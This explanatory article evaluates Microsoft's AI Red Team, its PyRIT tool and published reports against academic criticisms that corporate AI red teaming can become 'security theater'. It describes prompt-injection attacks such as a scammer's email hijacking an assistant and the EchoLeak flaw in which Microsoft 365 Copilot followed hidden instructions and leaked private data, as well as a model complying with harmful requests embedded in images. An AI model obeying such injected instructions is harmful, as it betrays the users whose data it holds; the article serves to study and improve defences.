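# Criticisms of corporate AI red teaming and how they apply to Microsoft

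## What does Microsoft's AI Red Team do?

AI red teaming means probing an AI system as an attacker or an ordinary user might, to find harmful or insecure behaviour. Microsoft, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia all have dedicated teams for it, according to CSO Online's *AI red teaming comes of age* (2026). Microsoft's group, the Microsoft AI Red Team, dates from 2018, and the company cites its work in blog posts and a yearly transparency report. How much it means to a customer or regulator that Microsoft red teamed a product depends a good deal on who probed it and what the company did about the faults.

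### From war games to chatbots

In *Red teams think like hackers to help keep AI safe*, a Microsoft feature from July 2024, Ray traces the term "red team" to Cold War simulation exercises at the US Defense Department, in which red teams played the Soviets and blue teams played the United States and its allies. Computer security specialists borrowed the term a few decades ago for groups that attack their own organisation's systems to find weak points before a real intruder does.

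Generative AI has broadened the meaning of "red teaming". In an August 2023 post on its security blog, Microsoft said AI red teaming covers two kinds of probing. Testers look for security faults, such as a way to steal the model or an opening for prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions into text the model reads and the model follows them. They also look for what Microsoft calls responsible AI harms, meaning harmful content or behaviour such as hate speech, stereotyping or encouragement of self-harm. Ordinary use can produce these harms, so the testers have to pose as ordinary users as well as attackers. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who leads the team, told CSO Online that one of its enduring personas is "a teenager with a potty mouth".

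A single result is also less reliable in an AI test than in a conventional security test. In conventional testing, the same tool used on the same input generally gives the same output. A generative model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so an attack that fails once may succeed on the next attempt. Dane Sherrets of the security company HackerOne told CSO Online that an attack might work one time in a hundred, or ninety times in a hundred. One successful attack therefore shows that the system can fail but not how often, and one failed attack is only weak evidence that the system is safe. The systems also change quickly. Developers may rewrite the metaprompt, the standing instructions that a product gives its model, and earlier tests then no longer describe the product exactly. In 2023, Microsoft advised running several rounds of testing and continuing to measure over time.

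Microsoft distinguishes red teaming a base model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, from red teaming an application that combines the model with search, filters and other software. Testing the model early can show how people might misuse it, but only testing the application can find faults in how the parts fit together.

### The team and its size

Microsoft says Siva Kumar formed the team in 2018, though CSO Online gives 2019. Its members were cybersecurity experts who worked on ordinary security vulnerabilities and on evasion attacks, in which someone alters an input to make a machine-learning model misread it. In SC Media's *An inside look at Microsoft’s AI Red Team*, a column from about April 2025, Siva Kumar recalled that when the team got early access to GPT-4, its existing tools, processes and catalogue of failures suddenly did not work, and it essentially had to start again.

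Meanwhile, another Microsoft group, led by Forough Poursabzi, had been studying whether generative AI could cause harm through deliberate misuse or through flaws its developers had overlooked. The groups joined forces. Ray says the people who came in included a neuroscientist, a linguist and a national security specialist, and that the team's members speak 17 languages between them.

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich et al., January 2025), written by 26 Microsoft authors, is the fullest public account of the team's work. It says the team focused mainly on application security in 2021 and has since devoted more and more of its operations to responsible AI harms, while still testing for data theft and leaked credentials. Between 2021 and October 2024, the team carried out over 80 operations covering more than 100 products. According to SC Media, 45%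 of those products were applications and features, 24% were models, 16% were plugins and 15% were copilots (Microsoft's name for its AI assistants).

The number of operations has grown quickly. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) gives 67 for 2024, and Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) gives more than 100 for 2025, about one and a half times as many. If the team spread its 67 operations evenly over 2024, then roughly two thirds of its operations between 2021 and October 2024 took place in the last ten months of that period.

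Even so, the team cannot be testing most of what Microsoft ships. From July 2025 to June 2026, the company held pre-release reviews of nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features. The counts of reviews and operations do not cover exactly the same period, and one operation can cover several products, but a hundred-odd operations a year are too few to cover most of those products and features. According to Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), submitted under a voluntary international reporting scheme, the AI Red Team manually tests the models and products that Microsoft designates as high risk. Product developers generally red team the others themselves, with tools and guidance from the experts, and the company looks at their work in its launch review.

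"Microsoft red teamed it" can mean that a product was attacked either by professionals with no stake in it or by its own developers. The best-known products get the professionals. Microsoft says that in 2024 the AI Red Team tested every flagship model added to its Azure OpenAI Service and every release of Phi, its family of small language models. Siva Kumar adds every flagship Copilot. In 2023 the company also committed to independent red teaming of all high-risk AI systems before deployment. When Microsoft calls the AI Red Team independent, it means that the team is independent of the product teams, though its testers are still Microsoft employees.

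Outsiders take part in some of the testing. Microsoft says in its 2026 report that over the previous year it worked with ten firms with general expertise in AI risk and red teaming, and with eight other firms and government institutes with specialist knowledge of dangers such as biological and chemical weapons. In a July 2026 blog post, *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, the company conceded that many of the highest-risk failures require technical, linguistic or regional knowledge that no single internal team can fully supply. It also announced an External Red Team Alliance, which combines unrestricted gifts to 18 university laboratories with a network of specialists who can join the red teaming directly.

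### What happens to a finding

Suppose a tester gets one of Microsoft's chatbots to encourage self-harm at least once by having a long, gloomy conversation with it. According to Ray, the red team sends such an issue to a separate group, the Responsible AI Measurement Team, which evaluates how much of a threat it poses.

That group's job is systematic measurement, which uses defined criteria and a defined sample to estimate how often a harm occurs. Microsoft's 2025 report describes the process. An AI model plays a hostile user and holds many simulated conversations with the product. Another model labels the harmful ones, following instructions written by human experts. Staff compare its labels with labels from people and improve them where needed. The metric is the share of conversations labeled harmful. For the imaginary chatbot, this would turn one tester's experience into something like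 a rate, at least for conversations like the simulated ones.

The next step is mitigation, a change to remove a fault or reduce its harm. The product team might add a classifier that detects and blocks such replies, rewrite the metaprompt, or limit how far a conversation can drift. Microsoft also uses measurement to judge whether mitigations work, so it can run the same test again afterwards.

The red team's formal role is limited to the start of this process. Bullwinkel and colleagues note in a diagram caption that the team is "tasked only with identifying risks", while the product teams have the resources to develop mitigations. When Microsoft announced their paper, it called red teaming the "first step", to be followed by measuring and managing risks. The company's 2026 report makes this division slightly less clear by describing the team's operations under "Measure", where the previous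 year's report had put them under "Map", the stage of finding risks. But it still treats adversarial testing and systematic measurement as separate activities.

It makes sense for one team to attack a product and another to fix it, because people are poor judges of their own repairs. The attackers do sometimes test again after repairs. For the Phi-3 models, Microsoft used what it calls break-fix cycles, in which testers and developers go through several rounds of red teaming and mitigation. Still, if Microsoft says just that the AI Red Team examined a product, a customer learns only that skilled people looked for faults. The customer would need other teams' records to find out how common the faults were and how many the product team had dealt with by launch.

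Microsoft's account of its best-known test has this same gap. Before the company released Bing Chat, its GPT-4-powered search assistant, in February 2023, responsible AI experts red teamed the base model. Microsoft wrote that August that dozens of security and responsible AI experts then spent hundreds of hours probing the new product. Their scope was the whole search experience, and they looked at both what an attacker could do and what regular users might run into. Their findings informed measurement and mitigations before the launch. In the post, Microsoft gave figures only for effort, not for faults found, fixed or left in place. The effort is also hard to gauge. If "hundreds of hours" is the total for the whole team, it comes to about one working week per person at most.

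### What PyRIT automates

As products multiplied, testing them entirely by hand became impractical, so the team built the Python Risk Identification Tool, or PyRIT, which Microsoft released as open-source software in February 2024. A tester starts with an objective, such as getting a chatbot to produce hate speech, and some seed prompts. PyRIT can generate variations on the prompts, disguise them in various encodings and send them to the target. It also has ready-made attack strategies, some of which work over several turns of conversation, and it can use one language model to try to get another to break its safety rules. A program then scores each response as a failure or not. This lets the tester make far more attempts and, by repeating an attack, estimate how likely it is to succeed.

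When the team uses PyRIT, people still decide what is worth attacking. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that an automated judge was good enough for simple questions, such as whether a reply contains explicit sexual content. It was less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity or weapons, so the team turns to human specialists in those fields. Both product teams and the AI Red Team use the company's automated tools. In April 2025 Microsoft also built PyRIT into Azure AI Foundry, its platform for customers who develop AI applications, so those customers can now run simulated attacks and produce their own red teaming reports.

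### The eight lessons

Bullwinkel and colleagues organise their paper around eight lessons, which in plain words are these:

1. **Begin with what the system can do and where people will use it.** A model that helps with creative writing can do far more damage if a hospital has it summarise patient records. And there is little point in attacking a small model with coded messages it is unable to read.
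2. **Simple attacks usually suffice.** Researchers have devised methods that calculate, from a model's inner workings, the exact input that will defeat it. These are expensive and typically need full access to the model. Real attackers mostly just write clever prompts, and the team often does as well or better that way.
3. **Red teaming differs from safety benchmarking.** A safety benchmark, a fixed set of test prompts and scoring rules, makes it easy to compare models on harms that people already know about. Red teaming takes more labour but can turn up new ones.
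4. **Automation covers more ground.** This is the case for PyRIT.
5. **People remain essential.** The authors have in mind specialist knowledge, familiarity with other languages and cultures, and the ability to sense how a reply would strike someone in distress.
6. **Responsible AI harms are everywhere and hard to measure.** Unlike most security faults, they depend on judgement about what counts as harm.
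7. **Language models make old security risks worse and add new ones.** An AI product can fall to an outdated software component like any other program, and it can also fall to instructions hidden in a document it reads.
8. **The work never ends.** No one can guarantee a safe system. A company can hope to make a successful attack cost more than it is worth.

Several of these lessons, especially the sixth and eighth, are also admissions. In their introduction, Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge "a healthy dose of skepticism" about whether current AI red teaming is effective. They cite two works on auditing AI systems and a 2024 paper by Feffer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, who ask whether red teaming is a silver bullet or security theater, meaning measures that reassure people without making them correspondingly safer. Bullwinkel and colleagues say they will address some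 of these concerns by sharing their experience, but they do not answer Feffer's group point by point. They come closest in their list of open questions, where they ask how the field should standardise its practices so that organisations can clearly communicate their methods and findings.

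## Why do critics call AI red teaming "security theater"?

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) borrowed the phrase "security theater" from arguments about airport screening, citing a 2014 *Atlantic* article about the US Transportation Security Administration. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, had just made red teaming part of federal policy. The order defined it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Feffer's group at Carnegie Mellon objected that this definition leaves out most of what a regulator would need to know: which risks testers should look for, who should take part, what resources they should have, and what the developer must do with the results.

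The group examined six publicly described exercises and 104 research papers to find out what companies and researchers meant by the term. It then compared its conclusions with comments that companies, campaigners and individuals had sent to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards body.

### Six exercises with one name

The researchers found the six exercises by searching for reports and news stories. For four of the exercises, they relied partly on the Frontier Model Forum's *What is Red Teaming?* (2023), in which members of this industry body, including Microsoft, describe their own work. The last column of this table is based on the citations in the Carnegie Mellon study.

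| System | Organisation | Main testers | Published examples of harmful behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | Microsoft | Microsoft staff | None cited |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | Outside experts | Some |
| Gopher | DeepMind | Another language model | Some |
| Claude 2 | Anthropic | Biosecurity experts | None cited |
| Several models | DEF CON, a hacker conference | People at the conference | None cited |
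| Claude 1 | Anthropic | Paid online workers | A dataset of 38,961 attacks |

The exercises had little in common. Anthropic's biosecurity experts tested whether a model could help someone cause harm by biological means. When Microsoft's testers first got GPT-4, they looked for as many kinds of failure as possible. Some organisations ran a single round, while others used each round to decide what to probe in the next. The online workers and the conference-goers had about 30 to 50 minutes per task, whereas red teaming in two cases lasted six or seven months before release. Under time pressure, some testers kept returning to whichever harm was easiest to produce and may never have reached the harder problems.

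Testers found harmful or risky behaviour in all six cases, but in none did this lead to a decision not to release the model. The sample was unlikely to include a cancelled release, because Feffer and colleagues worked from published reports, and a company that shelves a model after red teaming it has little reason to publish one. It is more telling that developers proposed or made various mitigations but often gave too little detail for the researchers to judge whether these had worked.

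The same cases also contain the study's best evidence for red teaming. All the models had already gone through other evaluations, such as automated toxicity scoring and question-answering benchmarks, but every exercise exposed harmful behaviour that these more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

### What exactly is the charge?

Feffer and colleagues say in their abstract that "gestures towards red-teaming", as the public literature defines it, "as a panacea for every possible risk verge on security theater". In their introduction, they object to the "bludgeoning use" of red teaming as "a catch-all response to quiet all regulatory concerns about model safety". They are criticizing a way of talking about red teaming. They call red teaming itself a potentially valuable "big-tent idea" and accept that companies may be using it well in private, along with other methods. A company with an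 excellent red team could still deserve the charge if it answered every safety question by mentioning the team.

The researchers show convincingly that the term "red teaming" covers very different activities, but they have less evidence that developers present it as a cure for everything. In the Frontier Model Forum document, Microsoft wrote that its red teaming was no replacement for measurement and mitigation at scale, and OpenAI wrote that its own exercise was "not a comprehensive evaluation of all possible risks". Some of the false reassurance may come from what people read into such accounts. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) describes developers holding up red teaming as proof of their responsibility and regulators counting on it to prevent social harms, while the public knows very little about how it is done.

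Feffer and colleagues could see only what companies had chosen to publish, as they acknowledge several times. Where they call an exercise's goals vague or its follow-up unclear, the company may have had clear goals and a thorough follow-up that it kept private. Their study therefore cannot establish that corporate red teaming is poor, but customers and regulators have much the same documents and cannot verify its quality from them.

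### The evidence on Bing Chat

Feffer and colleagues discuss Bing Chat only briefly, as an example of repeated rounds of testing by experts with few limits on their time. They also write that some early efforts that evaluators called red teaming were more about understanding a base model's capabilities "through open-ended experimentation" than about stress testing it. This criticism is about Microsoft, though they name neither the company nor the product.

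The source they cite, a web page on which Microsoft explains its approach to responsible AI in Bing, only partly supports the remark. Microsoft does say there that its work began with "exploratory analyses" of GPT-4, but it says these included extensive red team testing with OpenAI. The stated aim was specifically "to produce harmful responses", find avenues for misuse, and identify the model's capabilities and limitations, which most people would call stress testing.

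The Frontier Model Forum document would have been a better citation. In it, Microsoft describes a "more open ended and exploratory" first round in which more than 20 experts probed the raw GPT-4 model. More than 50 experts then tested Bing Chat in weekly sprints, each aimed at particular features and risks, and still found new problems. The remark is roughly fair to the first round but would be quite wrong about the second.

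The two documents also give different dates for the start of the work. Microsoft's web page dates it to the late summer of 2022, but in the Forum document the company says it became aware of GPT-4 in October. Perhaps different groups within Microsoft learned of the model at different times. Outsiders cannot find out, which illustrates how little they can rely on these summaries.

### Harms that people disagree about

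Feffer and colleagues sorted the 104 research papers in their survey by the kind of risk each one studied. They call a risk "dissentive" if people may disagree about how to define it and how serious it is, as with hate speech. Bomb-making questions are also dissentive, since some people would accept an answer in some contexts, and related information is already on Wikipedia. A risk is "consentive" if people agree on what it is and that it is dangerous, so a properly working system should not produce the output in any context. Leaking someone's private information is one example.

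Feffer and colleagues found 69 papers on dissentive risks, which may be acceptable in some settings, and 19 on consentive risks, which never are. Another 14 papers covered both. Two covered neither, because they called for testers to first work out from scratch what counts as harm. Feffer and colleagues conclude that researchers have put "undue effort" into dissentive risks at the expense of consentive ones. They add that trying to suppress contested outputs can make models so cautious that they refuse to explain how to buy a can of Coke.

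The search behind these counts probably favoured papers on dissentive risks, because two of its four terms were "jailbreak" and "llm jailbreak". A jailbreak gets a model past its safety rules, many of which are about offensive or dangerous content. The categories are also less distinct than their definitions suggest. Feffer and colleagues class phishing messages and insecure code as unacceptable in any situation, yet companies send their staff mock phishing emails, and teachers write insecure code for students to repair. The researchers do acknowledge that real risks lie on a spectrum. A survey of papers also shows only what researchers publish, which may be quite different from what a company's red team spends its time on.

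Still, the distinction helps predict where red teaming will give clear results. Friedler, Singh and colleagues (2023) had already reached a similar view in *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms*, after observing the DEF CON exercise. They argue that red teaming works better when everyone can agree that the tester has found a flaw. At DEF CON, more than 2,200 people attacked eight language models, working from a list of 21 challenges. One challenge was to make a model reveal a hidden credit card number. More than a thousand attempts succeeded, and a revealed number was clearly a failure. If testers look for "unfairness" without an agreed definition, people are likely to dispute each finding.

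Offensive content can fall on either side of this distinction. Friedler and colleagues count getting past an offensive-content filter as a clear outcome, because the tester only has to show that the filter failed. What the filter should block is a separate question, which whoever wrote its rules has already answered.

What Microsoft calls responsible AI harms are mostly dissentive, while ordinary security breaches are mostly consentive. So as the Microsoft AI Red Team has devoted more of its operations to responsible AI harms, it has moved towards findings that are harder to settle.

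Even when a flaw is well defined, failing to find it proves little. Friedler and colleagues warn against treating red teaming as a seal of approval, because testers can judge a system only on the tests they gave it. *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the results "a snapshot of possible outcomes under specific conditions".

### An umbrella term

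Some participants at DEF CON doubted that they were red teaming at all. They thought red teaming was for finding unexpected flaws, and the organisers had ruled that out by setting the challenges in advance.

Companies' comments to NIST show the same uncertainty. Google wrote that people often use "red-teaming" as a catch-all, and called this "confusing and potentially counter-productive". OpenAI and Mozilla wanted NIST to distinguish between red teaming a model and red teaming the system around it. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, cited a definition under which red teaming prompts look like ordinary language. That would exclude attacks that add a computer-generated string to a prompt, though Feffer and colleagues include such attacks in their survey. Even experienced firms asked NIST for concrete guidance, but they were less keen on obligations. Google wanted external red teaming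 only "where necessary and technologically feasible", while civil society groups often wanted outsiders involved from the start. Feffer and colleagues mention no comment from Microsoft.

Microsoft itself described AI red teaming as an umbrella term in 2023, as SecurityWeek reported. An umbrella term is not necessarily bad. *Red Teaming for Gen AI Harms*, from the UK communications regulator Ofcom, says there is no single, formulaic approach, but still offers ten good practices. The term becomes a problem when a company uses it as an assurance, because customers may picture something much more rigorous than what took place.

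*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025) traces part of the difficulty to the word "adversarial", drawing on 26 interviews and observations of three public red teaming events. Practitioners sometimes use the word narrowly, for someone who means to break the law or get access without permission, and sometimes for any test under extreme or unexpected conditions, including tests for bias and factual errors. OpenAI wrote in its GPT-4 documentation that "stress-testing" might be a better name for some of this work.

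Feffer and colleagues offer a bank of questions for a red team to answer before, during and after an exercise, rather than a definition of their own. Before starting, the team would state which version of the system it was testing, what safeguards were already in place, which vulnerability it was looking for and how much risk was acceptable. It would also record its members' expertise and likely blind spots. During the exercise it would note its methods and level of access. Afterwards it would state who could see the report, who was responsible for the repairs and how anyone would check that they worked. The researchers describe the questions as a starting point and leave evaluating them to future work. Even so, the answers would let readers see what a particular team had done, whatever the team called it.

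### Testing too narrowly and too late

Singh and colleagues want red teams to do more, as well as describe their work better. They point out that military and security red teams examine an organisation's habits and assumptions as well as its equipment. Researchers who studied disasters such as Three Mile Island and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger examined how normal routines had contributed. People who only type prompts into a finished chatbot would not discover, for example, that the launch schedule left no time to fix the problems they found. Singh and colleagues also complain that public red teaming events let people judge only systems that companies have already built. They ask whether the public is "an object being secured, or a resource being used".

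*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) makes the most detailed case that firms test models too narrowly and neglect the wider system. It proposes keeping model testing, which it calls the micro level, and adding a macro level that covers seven stages in a system's life, from the original idea to retirement. At the idea stage, a red team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all. At retirement, the team would check what happens to stored data and to people who had come to depend on the system. A "meta" level covers risks that emerge when AI systems, people and organisations interact. The paper also insists that companies track each finding, fix the important ones and verify the fixes. Without this, it says, red teaming becomes "merely a performative exercise", which comes close to the charge of security theater.

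Their paper is an argument and is not based on a survey of companies. They cite Bullwinkel and colleagues for the claim that many current approaches focus too much on models, so on this point the Microsoft AI Red Team is one of the critics. Agreement among the critics should count for less than agreement among unconnected critics would, because three people worked on both the 2023 and the 2025 Data & Society publications, and Majumdar and Pendleton belong to the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, the nonprofit that co-produced the later one.

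These proposals are also in some tension with the Carnegie Mellon study, in which Feffer and colleagues complain that red teaming has no defined scope. If it grew to include the decision to use AI, data management and the retirement of old systems, a company that said "we red teamed it" would be telling its customers even less. Those other checks may well be worth making, but a company could make many of them under other names. Feffer's and Friedler's groups both recommend using red teaming alongside separate methods such as audits and impact assessments, which seems clearer.

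### Microsoft's reply

Microsoft's best answer to the complaint about vagueness is the threat model that Bullwinkel and colleagues use to describe what they test. Its five parts are the system, the actor who might cause harm, the actor's techniques, the weakness that lets those techniques work, and the impact.

Their example is an AI assistant that summarises a user's email. The assistant is the system, the actor is a scammer who emails the user, and the technique is prompt injection. The weakness is that language models often fail to distinguish instructions they should follow from text they should only read. As a result, the assistant may show the user a malicious link. The impact depends on where the link leads, but the user could lose data or get malware.

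A finding in this form is precise enough for a developer to act on. The developer might screen incoming messages or stop the assistant from including links in its summaries, then try the same attack again. The example also shows why Microsoft insists on testing whole products as well as models, since a language model by itself has no inbox. Testing whole products answers much of Majumdar and colleagues' objection about narrowness. It doesn't answer their objection about timing, because when the red team fills in the "system" part of the scheme, someone has usually already decided to let an AI read the user's mail.

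The scheme is less useful for defining red teaming, because Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the actor can be harmless. Suppose a lonely user asks the email assistant for advice and gets a cold, hurtful reply. The user has attacked nothing, the "technique" is normal use, and people may disagree about whether the reply was a failure. Microsoft has good reason to test for such cases, but the term then covers much of what others would call ordinary product testing. Microsoft has also used the term inconsistently. Its Bing page mentions "non-adversarial stress-testers" separately from its red teamers, whereas under the 2025 scheme both groups could be red teaming.

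The five parts also describe only one attack or failure at a time. They would cover some of the questions in Feffer and colleagues' bank, such as what the team tested and which threat it considered. They leave out who was on the team, how long it had, how much risk the company was willing to accept and which dangers nobody looked for. Bullwinkel and colleagues still list standardisation as an open question.

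## Can outsiders check Microsoft's red teaming?

Outsiders can attack a Microsoft product once it is on the market and read what the company has written about its own tests, but they learn little from either about what the red team found in that product before launch. Feffer and colleagues suggest that every red teaming report should state, at a minimum, what resources the exercise used, whether it succeeded by goals set beforehand, what mitigations followed, and what other evaluations the system went through. They warn that without such details, red teaming could become just an "approval-stamping process" in which a company says only that it red teamed a product.

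### Five case studies and four questions

Outsiders can try to check Microsoft's red teaming using the 2025 paper by Bullwinkel and colleagues, which describes five individual operations. In the first, a model that reads both images and text usually refused typed requests for illegal content but often complied when the request was inside an image. In the second, testers combined a language model with speech software to build a working demonstration of an automated scam. In the third, they talked to a chatbot while posing as users in distress. In the fourth, they looked for gender stereotypes in an image generator. In the fifth, they found an ordinary software flaw in a video-processing service, where an outdated component could have let an attacker reach internal systems.

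| Case study | Resources used | Success by a measure set beforehand | Mitigation | Other evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image-reading model | Not given | No measure; the attack "often" worked | None described | None described |
| Automated scam | Not given | No measure; the demonstration worked | None described | None described |
| User in distress | Not given | No measure and no result | None described | None described |
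| Image generator | 50 images per prompt, but no cost | No measure; four sample images | None described | None described |
| Video processing | Not given | No measure; testers confirmed the flaw | Component updated and isolated | None described |

The paper describes a completed repair only in the video case, and it does not say whether anyone attacked the service again afterwards. For the distress case, it does not report how the chatbot replied, but describes guidelines that the team was still writing with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine. The paper names none of the five products, so a customer cannot tell whether theirs is among them.

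Bullwinkel and colleagues wrote to teach other red teams, and their case studies do that well. They also had good reason not to name a product that might still be open to attack. That reason is much weaker for the video service, which its developers had already fixed. It also doesn't explain why the paper gives no staff hours or costs. Feffer and colleagues point out that cost figures are fairly safe to publish and would help outside groups judge whether they could afford similar tests.

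### Phi-3 and the models that followed

Microsoft had already published more than this about its Phi-3 models. Its 2024 report *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* describes their break-fix cycle. Developers assembled safety training data, trained the model on it and ran benchmarks. The red team then attacked the model, using both single questions and longer conversations, and developers used the faults it found to shape the data for the next round.

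Microsoft's published results for the smallest Phi-3 model include a chart of the percentage of harmful replies the red team got before and after safety training, broken down by type of harm. The company cautioned that the percentages were inflated because testers were deliberately provoking the model. They therefore don't show how often an ordinary user would see a harmful reply. But they let readers compare the model before and after safety training, which none of the five case studies allows. The report is strong on two of Feffer and colleagues' four items, mitigations and other evaluations.

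Microsoft's red team tested the later Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English. Although the safety training had been in English only, Bullwinkel and colleagues report that refusals and resistance to jailbreaks carried over to the other three languages "surprisingly well". They say that less widely used languages need more investigation.

Microsoft's more recent documents describe its procedures in more detail than its results. Its 2026 transparency report has a long case study on two image generators, MAI-Image-1 (autumn 2025) and MAI-Image-2 (spring 2026). For the first, the team tested the raw model, switched on filters for prompts and images, tried the company's own hostile prompts, ran a public benchmark and then reviewed child safety separately. In that last review, the team found that the model might add children to a scene when the prompt only implied them. They made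 the filter stricter and accepted that it would also block some harmless images. This is a good disclosure because it describes the problem, the fix and the fix's drawback for users.

The numbers are harder to use. For MAI-Image-2, reviewers looked at more than 2,000 generated images and judged "only a very small number" potentially harmful. The report does not give that number, so readers cannot calculate a rate. It also says that Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and arrange meetings, showed "a higher degree of resistance" to attacks in its evaluations, but does not give a measurement or a baseline for comparison.

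Microsoft's *MAI-Cyber-1-Flash Model Card* (2026) has the same imbalance. The model helps security staff find and repair flaws in software, and the AI Red Team gave it a four-part assessment:

- benchmarks of dangerous cyber abilities, run in an environment cut off from the internet
- automated attacks that drew on more than a million jailbreak conversations
- hands-on testing by Microsoft's security experts
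- a separate assessment by an independent third party

The card reports that the model raised a scanning system's score on one benchmark from 88.4% to 95.95%, but it does not give the share of the automated attacks that succeeded. It says only that the model does well on internal safety evaluations and performs comparably to other Microsoft models. The card also does not name the outside assessor, who had "no critical-severity findings", or make clear how many findings were one level below critical.

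The details for MAI-Thinking-1, a general reasoning model, are spread across several documents. Microsoft AI's *MAI-thinking-1 model card*, written for the private preview, contains no safety results and refers readers to a technical report. That report, Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), has separate sections on internal and independent red teaming. The entry in Microsoft's online catalogue, Microsoft's *MAI-Thinking-1*, warns that the company has not evaluated the model for fully autonomous work on untrusted content without human oversight or other controls. Feffer and colleagues wanted companies to say which significant risks they had knowingly left untested, and this warning comes close to doing so.

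### Whose judgement is it?

Even a complete report would come from people on Microsoft's payroll. Some of the most useful writing about this problem also comes from within the company. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* was written by four people who listed Microsoft Research as their employer. Bullwinkel and colleagues thank one of them, Jina Suh, for feedback on their own paper. The four say they used no internal Microsoft information, and their essay gives reasons to worry about corporate red teaming in general rather than describing how Microsoft's team behaves.

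The essay's first concern is who decides what counts as harm. AI companies readily admit that their products will sometimes produce harmful content, but they seldom explain how they chose which harms to look for. The essay compares this with the early years of social media, when engineers and other employees at the platforms judged what to remove, partly by gut feeling. They were not much like the platforms' users around the world, and they often underestimated the abuse that women and minorities faced.

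Microsoft has a formal process for deciding what counts as harmful content, but the judgement is still the company's own. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the red team defines its categories of harmful content with Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, in line with the company's Responsible AI Standard. Microsoft says that more than 80 of its employees, from over 30 teams, helped to rewrite that standard for 2026. An outsider who thinks the standard neglects some harm will not learn much from hearing that a product passed red teaming.

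The essay's second concern is the position of the testers. Full-time employees have secure jobs, but they may be unable to refuse a red teaming assignment. They may also be unable to discuss their findings publicly without violating a confidentiality agreement or company norms. People hired for their knowledge of particular cultures or communities also work for the company and "may have conflicting incentives". Hiring contractors does not obviously help, since it can make the work harder to trace and weaken the workers' protections.

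The work can also be distressing. The essay warns that companies ignored the psychological cost of content moderation for too long and could repeat the mistake with red teaming. Bullwinkel and colleagues accept that testers may see a disproportionate amount of disturbing material. They say red teams need mental health support and ways to step back from the material, and that Microsoft's team draws on research into well-being. They give no figures on how its testers are doing.

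### Who can stop a release?

Feffer and colleagues write that an internal team may never recommend blocking a release, because doing so conflicts with its interests. An external team may be more willing to recommend it but usually has no power to enforce it. They suggest combining the two, provided that the company has to disclose what the testers recommended and how it responded.

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) describes how the company assesses its most advanced models for five dangerous capabilities: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive cyber operations, advanced autonomy, loss of human control, and large-scale manipulation. The company first screens a model with general benchmarks. If the model seems capable enough to be a concern, staff assess it more deeply and rate each risk as low, medium, high or critical. High or critical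 risks must be reduced to medium or low before release. Staff then send a recommendation to the Executive Officers responsible for AI governance, or to their delegates, who make the final decision.

In the framework, Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk that it cannot sufficiently mitigate. The framework also provides for internal audit, board oversight and anonymous reporting by staff, and says that employees who raise concerns are protected from retaliation. It does not give the red team a veto, which is defensible because someone has to weigh the team's findings against other evidence. But the final decision belongs to executives of the company that wants to sell the model, and outsiders do not see the recommendation those executives receive.

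Most of the failures that users complain about, such as a stereotyped picture or a cruel reply, are not threats to national security, so they would never reach this process and fall under Microsoft's wider programme instead. Microsoft is clearer about who reviews a product in that programme than about who can refuse to release it. Assessment teams checked the image generators at each release checkpoint. In the year to June 2026, a separate group considered more than 450 "Sensitive Uses", such as systems that affect access to healthcare. A Responsible AI Council, led by the company's president and its chief technology officer, meets quarterly. Outsiders would learn more from the number of releases that reviewers had delayed or refused than from the number of reviews.

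### Two faults that came out later

In March 2024 Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer, wrote to the US Federal Trade Commission and to Microsoft's board about Copilot Designer, the company's image generator. Jones was not on the AI Red Team but had been testing the product in his own time. He said it produced violent and sexualised images, sometimes from innocent prompts. He had been urging Microsoft for three months to withdraw it until it had better safeguards, and he alleged that the company was well aware of the problem.

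Microsoft replied that it was committed to addressing employees' concerns and appreciated their efforts to test its technology. It encouraged staff to use its internal reporting channels. It kept the product available but within days blocked some of the prompts Jones had complained about.

The second fault was EchoLeak, a security flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a worker's emails and files. The company Aim Security disclosed the flaw in June 2025. An attacker could send the user an email containing hidden instructions. When the user later asked Copilot a question, it might retrieve the email, follow the instructions and leak private data, without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, fixed it on its own servers and said no customers had been affected.

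The faults in both cases could have reached the public in several ways, not all of which are failures of red teaming. The red team may never have tested the product, or may have tested an earlier version. It may have tested the right version and missed the fault. It may have reported the fault, only for the product team's repair to fail. Or it may have reported the fault to someone who decided to launch anyway. Failing to test the right version or missing the fault would be a problem with the testing. Launching despite a reported fault would be a management problem, which a better red team would not solve.

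EchoLeak shows how hard it is to tell these apart. In January 2025, five months before Aim's disclosure, Bullwinkel and colleagues had used nearly the same kind of attack, the scammer's email, as their worked example, so the red team knew about this type of attack. They also wrote that developers can reduce the risk but cannot eliminate it, and should assume that a model given private information and untrusted text may reveal the information. But this doesn't show whether the team had found the route that Aim used. Jones's allegation, if true, would mean that people at Microsoft knew about the harmful images, but not that the red team had reported them before launch. To settle either case, an outsider would need a dated record of what the testers reported and who accepted the remaining risk.

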